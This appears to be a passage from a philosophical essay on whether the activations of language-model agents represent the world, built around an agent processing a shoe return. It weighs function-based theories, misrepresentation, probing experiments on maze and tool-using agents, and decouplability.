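In the next stage, people rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

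Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this tuning stage. When raters mark an answer down because it is false, the rating depends on how the world is. States that help the model give true answers then persist because of the information they carry, and a model that gives a false answer has failed at something its training selected for. The model needs no body or senses for this. Williams also accepts that tuning selects against false answers because they are false, whereas text prediction penalises them only if they are improbable.

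The argument depends heavily on what the raters know. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will prefer "Warsaw" and the tuning will reinforce it. The reward model is even further removed from the facts, since it processes only the prompt and the answer. This stage therefore selects most directly for text that raters approve of. Truth helps to explain their approval when they know the facts or check them, which is likely for capital cities. It is much less likely for whether a certain shop would have taken back a pair of shoes on a certain day, because a rater can usually only compare the agent's answer with the words on the returns page.

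### Reinforcement learning on tool tasks

Developers can also train an agent on tasks whose results a program can check. In the shoe case, they might build a mock shop, a working website with invented customers, orders and rules. The agent handles a whole return. A program then inspects the shop's database and gives a reward r, which is 1 if the customer got the refund or exchange she was entitled to and 0 if she didn't. In the simplest method, the change to the weights is proportional to

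r × ∇ log p(the agent's tokens | the transcript)

Here ∇ log p is the direction of weight change that makes those tokens more likely, so a successful run makes the agent's choices more likely in similar situations. The same click after the same transcript would have received no reward if the shop's software had rejected the refund, so this stage selects for actions that work in the shop. Such selection is a better source of functions that involve the world than a rater's approval is.

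Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, in which Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual 3D room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names as text, such as "This is a dax". It then earned rewards for following instructions, such as to pick up the dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's representations referred to the virtual objects.

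They judge SayCan differently, a robot whose language model breaks a request like "bring me an apple" into steps. Its developers never trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so having a robot body doesn't change what the model's states are about. The same is true of an ordinary chat model connected to a browser. It can press buttons in a real shop, but the results have never shaped its weights. Two agents could therefore behave alike on a returns page while only one had states with the function of tracking something about shops.

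Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for a possible exception. They count learning a task from examples in the prompt as genuine learning, and suggest that it could create temporary functions. On their view, an agent that presses "refund", gets an error message and changes its approach might acquire a new standard of success during the run. But the weights stay the same, so nothing selects the agent's new internal pattern for its effects and keeps it. It seems at least as natural to say that the error message brings out an ability the model already had from training.

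In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that recent robot models, whose training does depend on the results of their actions, are more interesting cases than SayCan. They leave tool-using agents as an open question, partly because it isn't clear what has the content: the language model, a planning component, the whole system or the loop over time. A theory based on function would have to answer this for each part separately. Training in the mock shop changes the model's weights, so it can give functions to activation patterns. If a programmer wrote the rule that shortens long transcripts, that rule has whatever function the programmer gave it.

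### What a matching structure has to do

Researchers sometimes infer that a model represents the world from the shape of its activations alone, without considering its training. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that colour words with similar meanings, such as "violet" and "blue", tend to produce similar activations. The pattern modestly matches the arrangement of the colours in a standard colour space. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in activations that follow the order of historical events and the positions of places on a map.

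These are structural correspondences. Internal states correspond structurally to things outside the model if there is a mapping f such that, whenever a relation R holds between states a and b, a matching relation S holds between f(a) and f(b). R and S can be different kinds of relation, so distance between vectors can correspond to years between events.

Williams argues that such a match cannot ground content by itself, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can also be a side effect. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model that captured only this usage would have a structure that also matched the colours.

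Like Gładziejewski, Williams requires the system to exploit the match. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, for example, but those differences don't meet this condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success at its tasks must depend on how well the internal structure matches the outside one, a condition the asteroids fail.

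There is some evidence of sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that models answer a question about Poland's capital partly by adding a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that models compute the offset between one country and its capital and apply it to another.

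An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing whether success depends on the match. They pushed a model's activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the city's real latitude and longitude. Pushing them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country. But Williams points out that the researchers scored the models on geographical truth, although the models had learned only to predict text and so should have been scored on the probability of their answers. The researchers also didn't test the rival hypothesis that the models were exploiting a match with how often words occur together.

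To test whether the content is about text or about the world, Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match either the real relations or the statistics of the text more closely, then comparing the effects on success. This requires cases where the relations and the statistics differ. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

Researchers could run a similar test on the shoe agent if its activations order return windows by length. A window of "10 working days" usually closes later than one of "12 days", so ordering them by the written numbers would put them the wrong way round. Researchers could rearrange the activations to fit each order and see which one helped the agent more with deadlines.

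Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this debate treats reference too narrowly, as a link between one word or state and one thing. People show that they are talking about Paris through many abilities, such as telling it apart from Paris, Texas, connecting it with the Louvre, and accepting correction if they have called it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. Human language contains traces of such profiles, and training turns these traces into numerical relations between a model's states. Rhee claims only that this may give models a derivative form of reference, without human perception, memory or understanding.

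This suggests a broader set of tests for the shoe pattern. A pattern about the return window should differ from the patterns for the warranty and the delivery slot, and it should change when the customer corrects the agent about the deadline. But a model could have an excellent profile for return windows in general and still have no state that tracks whether this shop's return window is open today.

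### The page's code, its words or the shop's policy

In the mock shop, the software stores a returns policy, such as 30 days from delivery, and applies it when someone presses "refund". It also writes a status label into the page's code and displays the notice "Returns open". When everything works, the label, the notice and the policy agree.

Function gives some reason to take the content to be the shop's policy rather than its notice. The click earned a reward because the shop's policy led it to accept the refund. If the shop had displayed the notice but refused the refund, the click would have earned nothing. The same reasoning counts against taking the content to be the state of the model's early layers. Those layers carry at least as much information about the pattern as the shop does, but no run earned a reward just for putting them in a certain state. Researchers know far more about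 the agent's training history than biologists know about the evolutionary history of frogs. They can read the code that calculates the reward, or retrain the agent in a shop with unreliable notices.

The frog also shows why this may not settle what the pattern represents. It has no separate way to detect food, so one could say that it represents small dark things and benefits because they are usually food. Similarly, if the mock shop's notices were always right, an agent that tracked only the notices would have earned the same rewards as one that tracked the policy. The pattern might then represent the notice rather than the policy. Philosophers still disagree about cases like this. More varied training would make the answer clearer, as would tests in which the label, the notice and the policy don't all match.

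| Possible content | Training history that favours it | Behaviour that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| The page's code | Rewards for finding the right label in the code, in shops built from one template | The pattern changes with the label when the visible notice stays the same |
| The words on the page | Rewards for reporting the notice correctly, whatever the shop does next | The pattern follows the notice across different templates, even when the order date shows that the window has closed |
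| The shop's policy | Rewards for correct refunds and exchanges, in shops where some notices are out of date and the agent has to check other evidence | The pattern follows the best evidence about the policy, whether it comes from a notice, an order date or an email |

All of these tests have to change something in the transcript, since a change to the hidden policy alone can't reach the activations.

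Williams's method of improving one match at a time is less useful for a pattern with only two forms. Suppose the notice is out of date and the pattern controls the button. Making the pattern match the policy will get more returns right than making it match the notice, but this favors the policy only because we count correct returns as successes. If success meant reporting the notice correctly, matching the notice would work better. We need the training history to determine which kind of success matters.

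History and behaviour can also support different conclusions about what a pattern is about. An agent might have been rewarded for correct returns and yet have a pattern that follows the notice even when all other evidence contradicts it. On Shea's approach, one could say that the pattern is about the policy but tracks it badly. That is defensible, though it makes the content depend on a history that has little effect on how the agent now works. The claim that the pattern is about the policy is much more convincing when the agent's behaviour also supports it.

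How far the pattern's function extends beyond text also depends on the program that gives the reward. If the program checks for a confirmation page but not the database, training selects for confirmation pages. Even a careful program checks only the mock shop, which has no merchant behind it. When the agent moves to a real shop, the pattern may still have the function of tracking whether the software behind the page will accept a refund, much as a frog in a new pond still hunts flies. Training in the mock shop gives less reason to think that the pattern is about what a real company owes its customers under its published terms.

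### Nothing at stake

All of this assumes that training can set standards that belong to the agent. Bickhard would deny this, because he derives such standards from the way living things maintain themselves. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros make the related argument in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that a language model is not the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals.

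Their objection is strong. A state can be wrong only by some standard, and if that standard belongs to the system, falling short of it should make a difference to the system. A bacterium that swims away from sugar may starve, but a wrong click doesn't harm the model, because people keep its computers running. The click may instead harm the customer, who could lose her refund, and the developer, who could lose her business, so the standards seem to be theirs. A reader's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post compares models to PID controllers, simple devices that hold a quantity such as an oven's temperature at a set value. Engineers tune a controller until it works well, so its internal states, like a model's, are there because they guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge the success.

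Defenders of selection-based theories reply that standards need not come from self-maintenance, which is only one of the sources on Shea's list. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. Their ability to find the right river has a function, and a salmon that takes the wrong one makes an error, even though finding the right one would not keep it alive. The ability exists because it helped earlier salmon breed. Similarly, training would probably have weakened or overwritten the shoe pattern if the pattern had not helped, even though nothing was at stake for the model. The parallel is imperfect because a salmon keeps itself alive for years before it spawns.

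Functions can also come from design. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people make many choices when they build a model, so it undergoes selection at least as much as other artefacts do. A smoke alarm is supposed to detect smoke, and it fails if it stays silent in a fire, even though the fire doesn't matter to it. But the alarm seems to have this function because of what its makers and buyers want, and their wants already have content. If the shoe pattern got its function only this way, its content would derive from the content of people's wants. That would not solve the vector grounding problem, because a solution requires content that does not depend on human interpreters.

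Learning provides a stronger reply because it can produce the pattern without anyone intending it. The developers of the mock shop chose what to reward, but they may not know that the pattern exists. Breeders likewise chose which sheepdogs would have puppies, but a sheepdog sees a sheep regardless of what the breeders had in mind. Bickhard could still point out that the dog has needs of its own, a weakness that any example from biology will share.

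The reply shows at most that a trained state can have a standard that no interpreter gave it. It doesn't show that success matters to the agent, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that content must mean something to a subject. The reply also makes it hard to deny that a PID controller that software tunes automatically has content. A selection theorist must either accept that such a device has simple contents or add a requirement, such as Rowlands's condition that a state combine with others.

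Training may also give a model's states functions that don't fit human categories. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that the contents of these states may be partly or fully "alien", because a model's training is so unlike a human life. For example, the shoe pattern might have the function of tracking whether a click on "refund" will earn a reward. In a mock shop that rewards only correct refunds, when the customer wanted her money back, the click would earn a reward exactly when the window was open. A probe trained on those runs would label the pattern "window open".

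## Misrepresentation: telling a false state from an ignored one

The shoe pattern can be wrong about the return window only if it still represents the window when the error occurs. Such errors were hard to explain under early physical theories of content, in which a state represents, roughly, whatever causes it or whatever it carries information about.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post for interpretability researchers, illustrates the problem with an example it tentatively credits to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. Cows in the dark evidently cause the same inner state as horses do. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "horse, or cow at night", which accurately describes what was there. The same reasoning would excuse any other mistake, since each new cause would become part of what the state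 means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

Suppose the shoe pattern takes its "open" form when the order date shows that the customer is in time, and also whenever the page has a banner reading "Returns open". One day the shop leaves the banner up after the window has closed. The pattern is "open", the agent presses "refund", and the shop refuses. The pattern would naturally be called wrong if it means "window open". But if it means whatever causes it, it means "window open or banner shown", which was true. A more accurate probe wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same activations in every run.

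The post's solution is to appeal to function, following Ruth Millikan. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, a banner over a closed window never earned the agent a reward in training, so "or banner shown" is not part of the pattern's function. The pattern was supposed to track the window, so it was false when the banner appeared over a closed one.

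This works only if some of the banners in training were out of date. Theorists also disagree about which failures count as misrepresentation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes cases where something goes wrong in producing an activation from cases where the machinery works properly but the environment is uncooperative. She notes that some function theorists usually deny that the second kind is misrepresentation. An out-of-date banner is a case of the second kind. An agent that treats a closed window as open because it subtracted two dates wrongly is a less controversial example of misrepresentation.

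One reader who commented on the post rejects the appeal to function and ties error to prediction. On this view, the "horse" state is mistaken if it makes the observer confident that a torch would reveal a horse. If the observer gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow" described the state accurately all along. Researchers could try this with an agent by measuring, just after it presses "refund", the probabilities the model assigns to a confirmation page and to a refusal. This has the advantage of needing no training records. But an expectation can only be wrong if it already has content, so the proposal helps identify what a state means without explaining how it came to mean anything.

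### Should the possibility of error be a requirement?

Harding lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion alongside information and use. She offers all three as building blocks for theories of representation, not as a strict definition. She includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it processed "waltzes" as a verb. That suggestion makes sense only if some state in the model can represent a noun as a verb. For Harding, an activation is incorrect when it causes later processing, working as usual, to treat the input as having a property it lacks. This usually, but not always, worsens the model's performance.

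Yetman leaves misrepresentation off his list of conditions, mainly because he thinks representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, without the rest of the system that uses them. In his examples, someone with a perfectly accurate map of Toronto will get lost every time if they hold it with north pointing south, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine as long as they stay on them. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false.

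The map examples show that nobody can infer a false state from a failed action, or a true one from a successful action, which matters a great deal in practice. But they don't count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible and already allows for harmless errors. The second example even relies on error, since it works only if the driver's map is wrong about the side streets. The point about knowledge is weaker still. If the shop had closed the window without telling anyone, someone who in fact knows that it is open would have had a false belief, and presumably the same kind of brain state would have carried that belief.

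Leaving error out also creates a problem. The shoe pattern could meet all of Yetman's conditions for "window open" and equally well for "window open or banner shown", so those conditions don't make its response to a stale banner a mistake.

Harding's argument doesn't show that researchers need a separate experiment for misrepresentation. The possibility of error is better understood as a requirement on theories of content. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats her criterion as redundant for its own purposes, because a model that represents truth could always assign a claim the wrong truth value. The same seems to hold for the return window. If there is good reason to think that the pattern means "window open" and not some disjunction, it follows that the pattern is false when it occurs while the window is closed.

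### Three diagnoses of a failed return

Error can also help explain behaviour that otherwise looks foolish. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, describe Alice, a student waiting for a bus that the company cancelled the day before. A rational agent that represents its situation well enough will choose means that are likely to work. Waiting for a cancelled bus won't work, so Alice is either irrational or wrong about her situation. Since there is no sign that she is irrational, the sensible conclusion is that she falsely believes the bus is coming.

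We can't assume that a language model agent acts on its internal states. Models often fail to call tools that they need, even when a probe can decode the need. Suppose an agent presses "refund" after the refund window has closed. Its internal pattern for whether the window is open may be false, and the agent acted on it. The pattern may instead be true, and the agent ignored it. Or the probe may have misread the activations, so the researchers are wrong about what the pattern was. The following observations help to separate these explanations.

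| Diagnosis | Probe's reading | The agent's answer when the customer asks if she can still return the shoes | Effect of switching the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and acted on | "Open" | Yes | The agent presses "exchange" |
| True and ignored | "Closed" | No | The answer changes to yes, although the click had never followed the pattern |
| Misread by the probe | Either | Conflicts with the reading | Neither the click nor the answer changes as predicted |

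None of these is conclusive alone. The model might work out its answer only when the customer asks, and an edit may have no effect because later layers recover the facts from the transcript. Yetman's upside-down map suggests that the pattern could also be true but the agent uses it the wrong way round. Switching it would then change the click reliably, but in the wrong direction. Sometimes the failure has nothing to do with the window, such as when the agent clicks in the wrong place.

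When a pattern appears to be false, the probe may have misread it, and this possibility usually gets too little attention. Suppose the pattern is false in only 2% of runs, and the probe misreads one pattern in ten at random. In 1,000 runs, it will correctly identify 18 of the 20 false patterns, but it will also misread 98 of the 980 true ones as false. Fewer than one in six of the patterns that appear false will actually be false.

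Researchers make this worse by normally training probes with the true facts as labels, which penalises a probe whenever it correctly detects the model's error. If the activations also contain an accurate trace of the order date, the probe may learn to read that trace and miss the false state that the agent acts on. One remedy is to train the probe only on runs in which the agent answers the customer correctly, and then apply it to the failures. Another is to use several probes. Harding argues that no single probe is likely to match the way a model's later layers read its activations, so it is safer to rely on a reading when every plausible and accurate probe agrees.

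### Maps decoded from a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt at this kind of diagnosis in an agent, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Like Okcu and colleagues, they studied GPT-OSS 20B in simulated mazes. Theirs ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open rooms to layouts with no loops. At every step, the model received the whole maze as text, with one token for each square, and chose to go up, down, left or right.

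The agent's moves were less often optimal in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a maze with no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the agent's goals explain these failures, and it need not have been wrong about the layout.

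To find out what the agent had right about the layout, the researchers took activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason, mostly from a middle layer. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produced a picture of the maze, which they call a cognitive map, a term from research on animal navigation.

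A non-linear probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in the 11×11 mazes. A linear probe identified 39.1% in those mazes. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the layout non-linearly, but the linear probe was unlikely to do well however the model encoded the layout. It could only add a contribution from the activations to a separate one from the coordinates, so its score for "agent here" had to rise or fall across the squares in the same way in every maze.

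The decoded maps were blurry. They usually marked the true squares of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and missed many walls. The most likely square for each was, on average, less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes. Some of the blur may come from the probe. The researchers repeated the rarer types of square in the training data until all types were equally common, which encourages a probe to report agents and goals where there are none. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, much as Okcu and colleagues found with their probes.

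Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the mazes without loops to 88.4% in some of the most open ones. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures may be due to an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Of the three diagnoses, such failures fit the one in which the agent acts on a false map.

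Other results in the same paper make this doubtful. Averaged over the five maze sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal in the real maze, while 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. An agent that chose its moves by the decoded map should show the opposite pattern. Most of the moves that were suboptimal on the map were optimal in the real maze, from 86.6% in the smallest mazes to 61.1% in the largest. Either the probe decoded the activations incorrectly, or the agent got better information from the text of the maze while it reasoned.

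The 57.9% also has no baseline, and a wrong move can match a wrong map by luck. If a map has a single best move, a randomly chosen wrong move has up to a one-in-three chance of being that move, and in open mazes two moves are often equally good. The 37.4% in mazes without loops is therefore not very impressive. A useful baseline would be maps with the same amount of error in random places.

The researchers tried to allow for the blur by considering the three, five or ten most likely squares for the agent and the goal. More of the agent's moves then counted as optimal on the maps than in the real maze. They take this to mean that the agent plans over a range of plausible positions. But every extra candidate square adds moves that count as optimal, so the figure would rise even if the agent didn't plan this way.

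Finally, they tried activation patching in 7×7 mazes where moving the agent or the goal changed the best move. In 456 attempts, copying activations from one version of the maze to the other at a single layer never changed the agent's move, even at the tokens from which they had decoded the maps. Patching worked only when they replaced the activations at all layers at once, either at the maze's tokens or at the token just before the move. Doing this at the maze's tokens is close to giving the model a different maze. The result leaves "false and acted on" without causal support, though it doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information in the decoded maps, since the model may spread it over many layers. The 57.9% is best read as the share of failures that a false map could explain, if the agent has such a map and uses it.

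### Detecting a wrong tool call

Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the agent's errors directly, without decoding what the agent is wrong about. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) did this for tool calls in areas such as personal finance, health and shopping. They removed the correct call from each recorded conversation, had the model write its own, and labelled the new call wrong if its tool name or arguments didn't match the original. They trained a small network to predict this label from the model's final-layer activations at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the end of the call.

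| | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the detector | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy of always guessing "correct" | 76% | 57% | 83% |
| Share of wrong calls detected | 53% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy of asking the model repeatedly | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The detector's best accuracy, 86.4% for GPT-OSS 20B, is ten points better than always guessing that the call is correct, but it missed nearly half of the wrong calls. For Qwen-7B, it did worse than the constant guess. The true figures for GPT-OSS and Llama could be lower, because the detector may have trained on some of the calls it was scored on. The researchers describe setting aside only a fifth of their 2,411 calls for testing, but the results for these two models cover all of them. A simpler method, running the same request several times and checking whether the calls agreed, was more accurate for every model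 but takes more computation.

Even a perfect detector could work without reading a false representation. The success of repeated runs suggests that detectors more likely work because models tend to make mistakes where they are uncertain. Final-layer activations determine the probabilities of the next token, so a classifier can easily detect uncertainty from them. A state that varies with the difficulty of the request would predict errors well without being wrong about anything. If some state had the content "this call is probably wrong", it would predict errors by being true.

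Healy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell by comparing text whether two calls are equivalent, so some calls labelled as incorrect may have been acceptable. The detector also uses activations from the arguments the model has already written, so it may respond to unusual arguments whatever their cause.

Finding a false representation requires a more specific hypothesis. Suppose the agent requests a refund for the wrong order. Researchers could train a probe to identify which order the model has selected and apply it before the model writes the refund call. If the activations indicate the wrong order, and editing them to indicate the right one corrects the call, then a false state caused the mistake. If they already indicate the right order, the mistake came later.

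### Errors the agent can detect

So far, researchers have been the ones comparing the agent's states with the facts. Bickhard thinks the system must be able to make this comparison itself. Bielecka and Miłkowski report that he tests any naturalistic theory of content by whether it can account for a system detecting error when its actions don't turn out as expected. They also quote Fodor's contrast between Macbeth and a frog. Macbeth sometimes takes an illusion for a dagger and the frog sometimes snaps at a pellet, but only Macbeth can discover the mistake.

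An agent that presses "refund", reads "the return period has ended" and then presses "exchange" may not pass this test, though it seems to. Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish a system that merely responds to a discrepancy from one that is sensitive to whether its representation was accurate. A Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast, but it can't check whether its own measure of the speed is right. A controller that compared two independent speed gauges could check this, and might discover that one was faulty. Bielecka and Miłkowski also point out that many trained networks don't detect discrepancies at all when in use, because nothing in the network changes.

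That last point applies to a model's weights but not to the whole agent, because the refusal goes into the transcript and changes the activations at the next step. The loop can therefore supply feedback that a single pass through the network lacks. This doesn't show that the agent detects an error, since the shop's software did the checking. The agent may only be responding to new text, just as it would if the window had been open a moment ago and had since closed.

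A harder test would use unexplained failures. The shop could return "request failed" whether the window had closed, the server was busy, or the login had expired. An agent sensitive to accuracy should look for the cause, for example by comparing the order date with the banner, and revise the window pattern only if the window was the problem. It should also correct anything else that depended on the mistake, such as an earlier assurance to the customer that she was in time. An agent that tried "exchange" after every failed refund would behave more like the governor.

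This kind of revision would also help with the disjunction problem. If the agent comes to treat the window as closed while the banner is still up, and the pattern switches to "closed", the pattern can't mean "window open or banner shown", because the banner is still there. The agent has treated the banner as evidence about the window and found it unreliable. Bielecka and Miłkowski similarly regard sensitivity to error in general as evidence for a state's content. That seems a better use for it than Bickhard's, because a frog that can never discover its mistake may still have made one, if its snapping has the function of catching flies.

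The evidence on how well agents notice their failures is mixed at best. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that confidently call invalid or outdated tools and wrongly assume the calls succeeded. Arghal and colleagues originally planned to include mazes in which the agent could see only nearby squares and had to explore. They gave the model its full history, including the dead ends it had already found. GPT-OSS 20B still returned to those dead ends, retraced its steps needlessly and walked into walls, even with more time to reason. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next move and rarely about past ones. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, didn't walk into walls but did return to known dead ends.

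These were informal observations of models weaker than today's, and mazes may be unusually hard for systems that learned mainly from text. Still, the observations show that an agent can fail to learn from a failure recorded in its transcript. To tell whether such an agent has a false state or ignores a true one, researchers could probe its activations for the dead end just before it heads back into it. If the activations still mark the route as blocked, the agent has the correction and isn't using it.

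## Decouplability: states that outlast what they are about

A record of a dead end is most useful when the dead end is out of sight. Similarly, the shoe pattern has to guide a choice at step 7, after the page that showed the open window has gone from the browser. Philosophers call a state decouplable if it can persist or be used when what it represents is absent. Gallagher and Rowlands argued for years about what decoupling involves, and part of their dispute concerns how the brain controls fast movements.

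### A circuit that runs ahead of the arm

When someone reaches quickly for a cup, the brain has to correct the hand's path before it can use any feedback from the arm. That feedback is delayed by at least 200 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Computational Thinkers*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides based on a 1999 paper by Andy Clark and Rick Grush. Yet people make many corrections in the first 70 milliseconds of a reach.

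Clark and Grush explain these corrections with an emulator, a circuit that receives the arm's starting state and a copy of the current motor command, and predicts the feedback that should follow. The brain can then use the prediction without waiting for feedback from the arm. In simple simulated versions, parts of the circuit stand for particular quantities, such as the angle of the elbow. Clark and Grush treat these states as stand-ins for the arm's next position, which it hasn't reached yet. But they concede that the states still depend on continuing input, so the states are only partly decoupled.

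A circuit of this kind could also run without movement. In a simulation by Mel, a robot walked among wire-frame shapes while a neural network learned to predict the next view from the current view and the robot's motor command. Later, the robot could block its visual input, disable its walking and keep issuing commands. The network then produced the views the robot would have seen if it had walked around the shape.

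### Is being wrong enough?

Gallagher (2008), in *Are minimal representations still representations?*, argued that states like the emulator's are not representations, and rejected Rowlands's deeds on similar grounds. A prediction of where the hand will be comes before the next feedback, but it depends on the current motor command and the feedback that has just arrived, so Gallagher doesn't see how it could be detached from the movement. If someone did detach the circuit, it would stop controlling the reach, although it might serve memory or imagination. Likewise, a person who moves their fingers as if to catch a ball when no ball is in the air isn't making a catch.

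Gallagher is right about the circuit while it is guiding a reach. But decouplability is an ability, which a circuit can have without using it, just as a plugged-in laptop can still run on its battery. Mel's robot used the same network both coupled and decoupled, so the network's dependence on visual input during a walk didn't stop it from standing in for unseen views later. The objection is stronger against an emulator that can run only during movement. The Edinburgh slides allow for such a case, but add that one would then need a reason to think the emulator's states stand in for something rather than merely carry information about it.

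*Minimal Representing* (Wheeler, 2008) defines decouplability more exactly in a reply to Gallagher. An element is decouplable when the system is designed to let it become active without the stimuli that usually trigger it. Thinking about the beer in Munich while sitting on a bus in Edinburgh requires such states, but playing squash may not. Wheeler denies that the minimal representations he believes in must be decouplable, and admits that the link between decoupling and representation seems less clear each time he thinks about it.

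In 2012, Rowlands responded by proposing a weaker decouplability requirement. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he writes that "all the decouplability we can reasonably require can be found in misrepresentation". A cricketer who points his fingers up when they should point down, and so drops the ball, is still trying to make a catch, even though his movement is decoupled from the ball's actual path. So Gallagher's complaint that a decoupled deed would no longer be part of the action doesn't apply.

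Gallagher answered in 2015 that imagining an action is not misrepresenting it. People can imagine something they shouldn't do and never will do, perhaps for a good reason, without being wrong about anything. Likewise, someone who correctly remembers yesterday's catch has a state about an absent ball, and that state contains no error.

This reply succeeds because it shows that two abilities are involved and Rowlands has accounted for only one of them. On the strong reading, a state is decouplable if it can still stand for something, and guide behaviour accordingly, when that thing is absent. On the weak reading, it only has to be capable of being wrong. A correct memory of something absent is decoupled in the strong sense, while a cricketer who misjudges a ball in plain view is wrong about something present.

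But it doesn't follow that only strongly decouplable states represent. A car's fuel gauge can't indicate the level in a disconnected tank, yet it can give a wrong reading for the tank it is connected to, and most people would say it represents the level. Strong decouplability seems more useful as evidence of representation than as a requirement for it. It rules out devices like a gun's firing pin, which can never stand in for a trigger pull that didn't happen.

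Gallagher also doubts that being wrong requires a representation. In his 2007 review of Rowlands's book, he describes a mountain that looks climbable from a distance but turns out not to be. On his account, the relation between the climber's body and the mountain changed as the climber got closer, and the climber didn't correct a false representation. This is less convincing if the climber packed ropes for a route that never existed, since the mistake then affected what the climber did before getting any closer.

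Even strong decoupling wouldn't persuade everyone that a state is a representation. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that whether thinking about absent things requires representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. Rowlands (2017), in *Arguing about representation*, says that trying to establish whether cognition requires representations has no practical or theoretical use, though he allows that there may be a fact about whether a given item is one. Researchers can at least test whether a given state of a language model agent is decouplable on either reading.

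### Rereading or remembering

The strong reading is hard to apply to agents because it isn't obvious when something is absent. By step 7 the returns page may have left the browser but not the transcript, so an agent that seems to remember the open window may instead be reading the old text again.

In his review, Gallagher borrows an example from John Haugeland. Someone riding from Aix to Ghent might have the directions in their head, follow the road signs, or let the horse and the landscape guide them along a familiar road. An agent with a complete transcript could be relying on the transcript at every step, as a rider relies on road signs.

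Ordinarily, the activations can't contain more information than the transcript does, so an agent can't remember the return window if no trace of it remains in the transcript. The interesting cases are those where the page's text is gone but other traces remain. Some of these traces may be in plain words, such as a note that the customer can still return the item, and an agent that relies on such a note is still reading the transcript rather than remembering the return window.

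Researchers could look for another kind of trace by deleting the page at step 7 while keeping the vectors the model had already computed for steps 4 to 6. The model computed those vectors with the page in its input, so they may contain information about the window even if the words at those steps are about something else, such as the customer's address. In a control run, the model would process the same steps again without the page. If the shoe pattern distinguished open windows from closed ones only when researchers kept the old vectors, a trace in the activations would have outlasted the text. In normal use, this trace would disappear with the page, because servers like Codex's can reuse vectors only when the text before them is unchanged.

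Two other tests don't require deleting anything. One is whether the agent can have a state about a future step, which has no text to reread yet. The other is whether it can hold content without writing it down. Recent experiments are relevant to all three tests, though none used a returns page or anything very similar.

### When most of the history is gone

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, removed most of an agent's history and measured what probes could still decode. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long agent runs. A language model labelled the points where the agent should condense its history ("compression") and those where it needed earlier evidence no longer in its input ("recall"). They then gave Qwen3.5-9B the text up to each point and trained linear probes on its activations at the last token.

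The probes' AUC was 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. A baseline using only simple facts about the run, such as input length and number of turns, scored 0.758 and 0.549. So the need for recall, in particular, doesn't depend only on how long the agent has been working.

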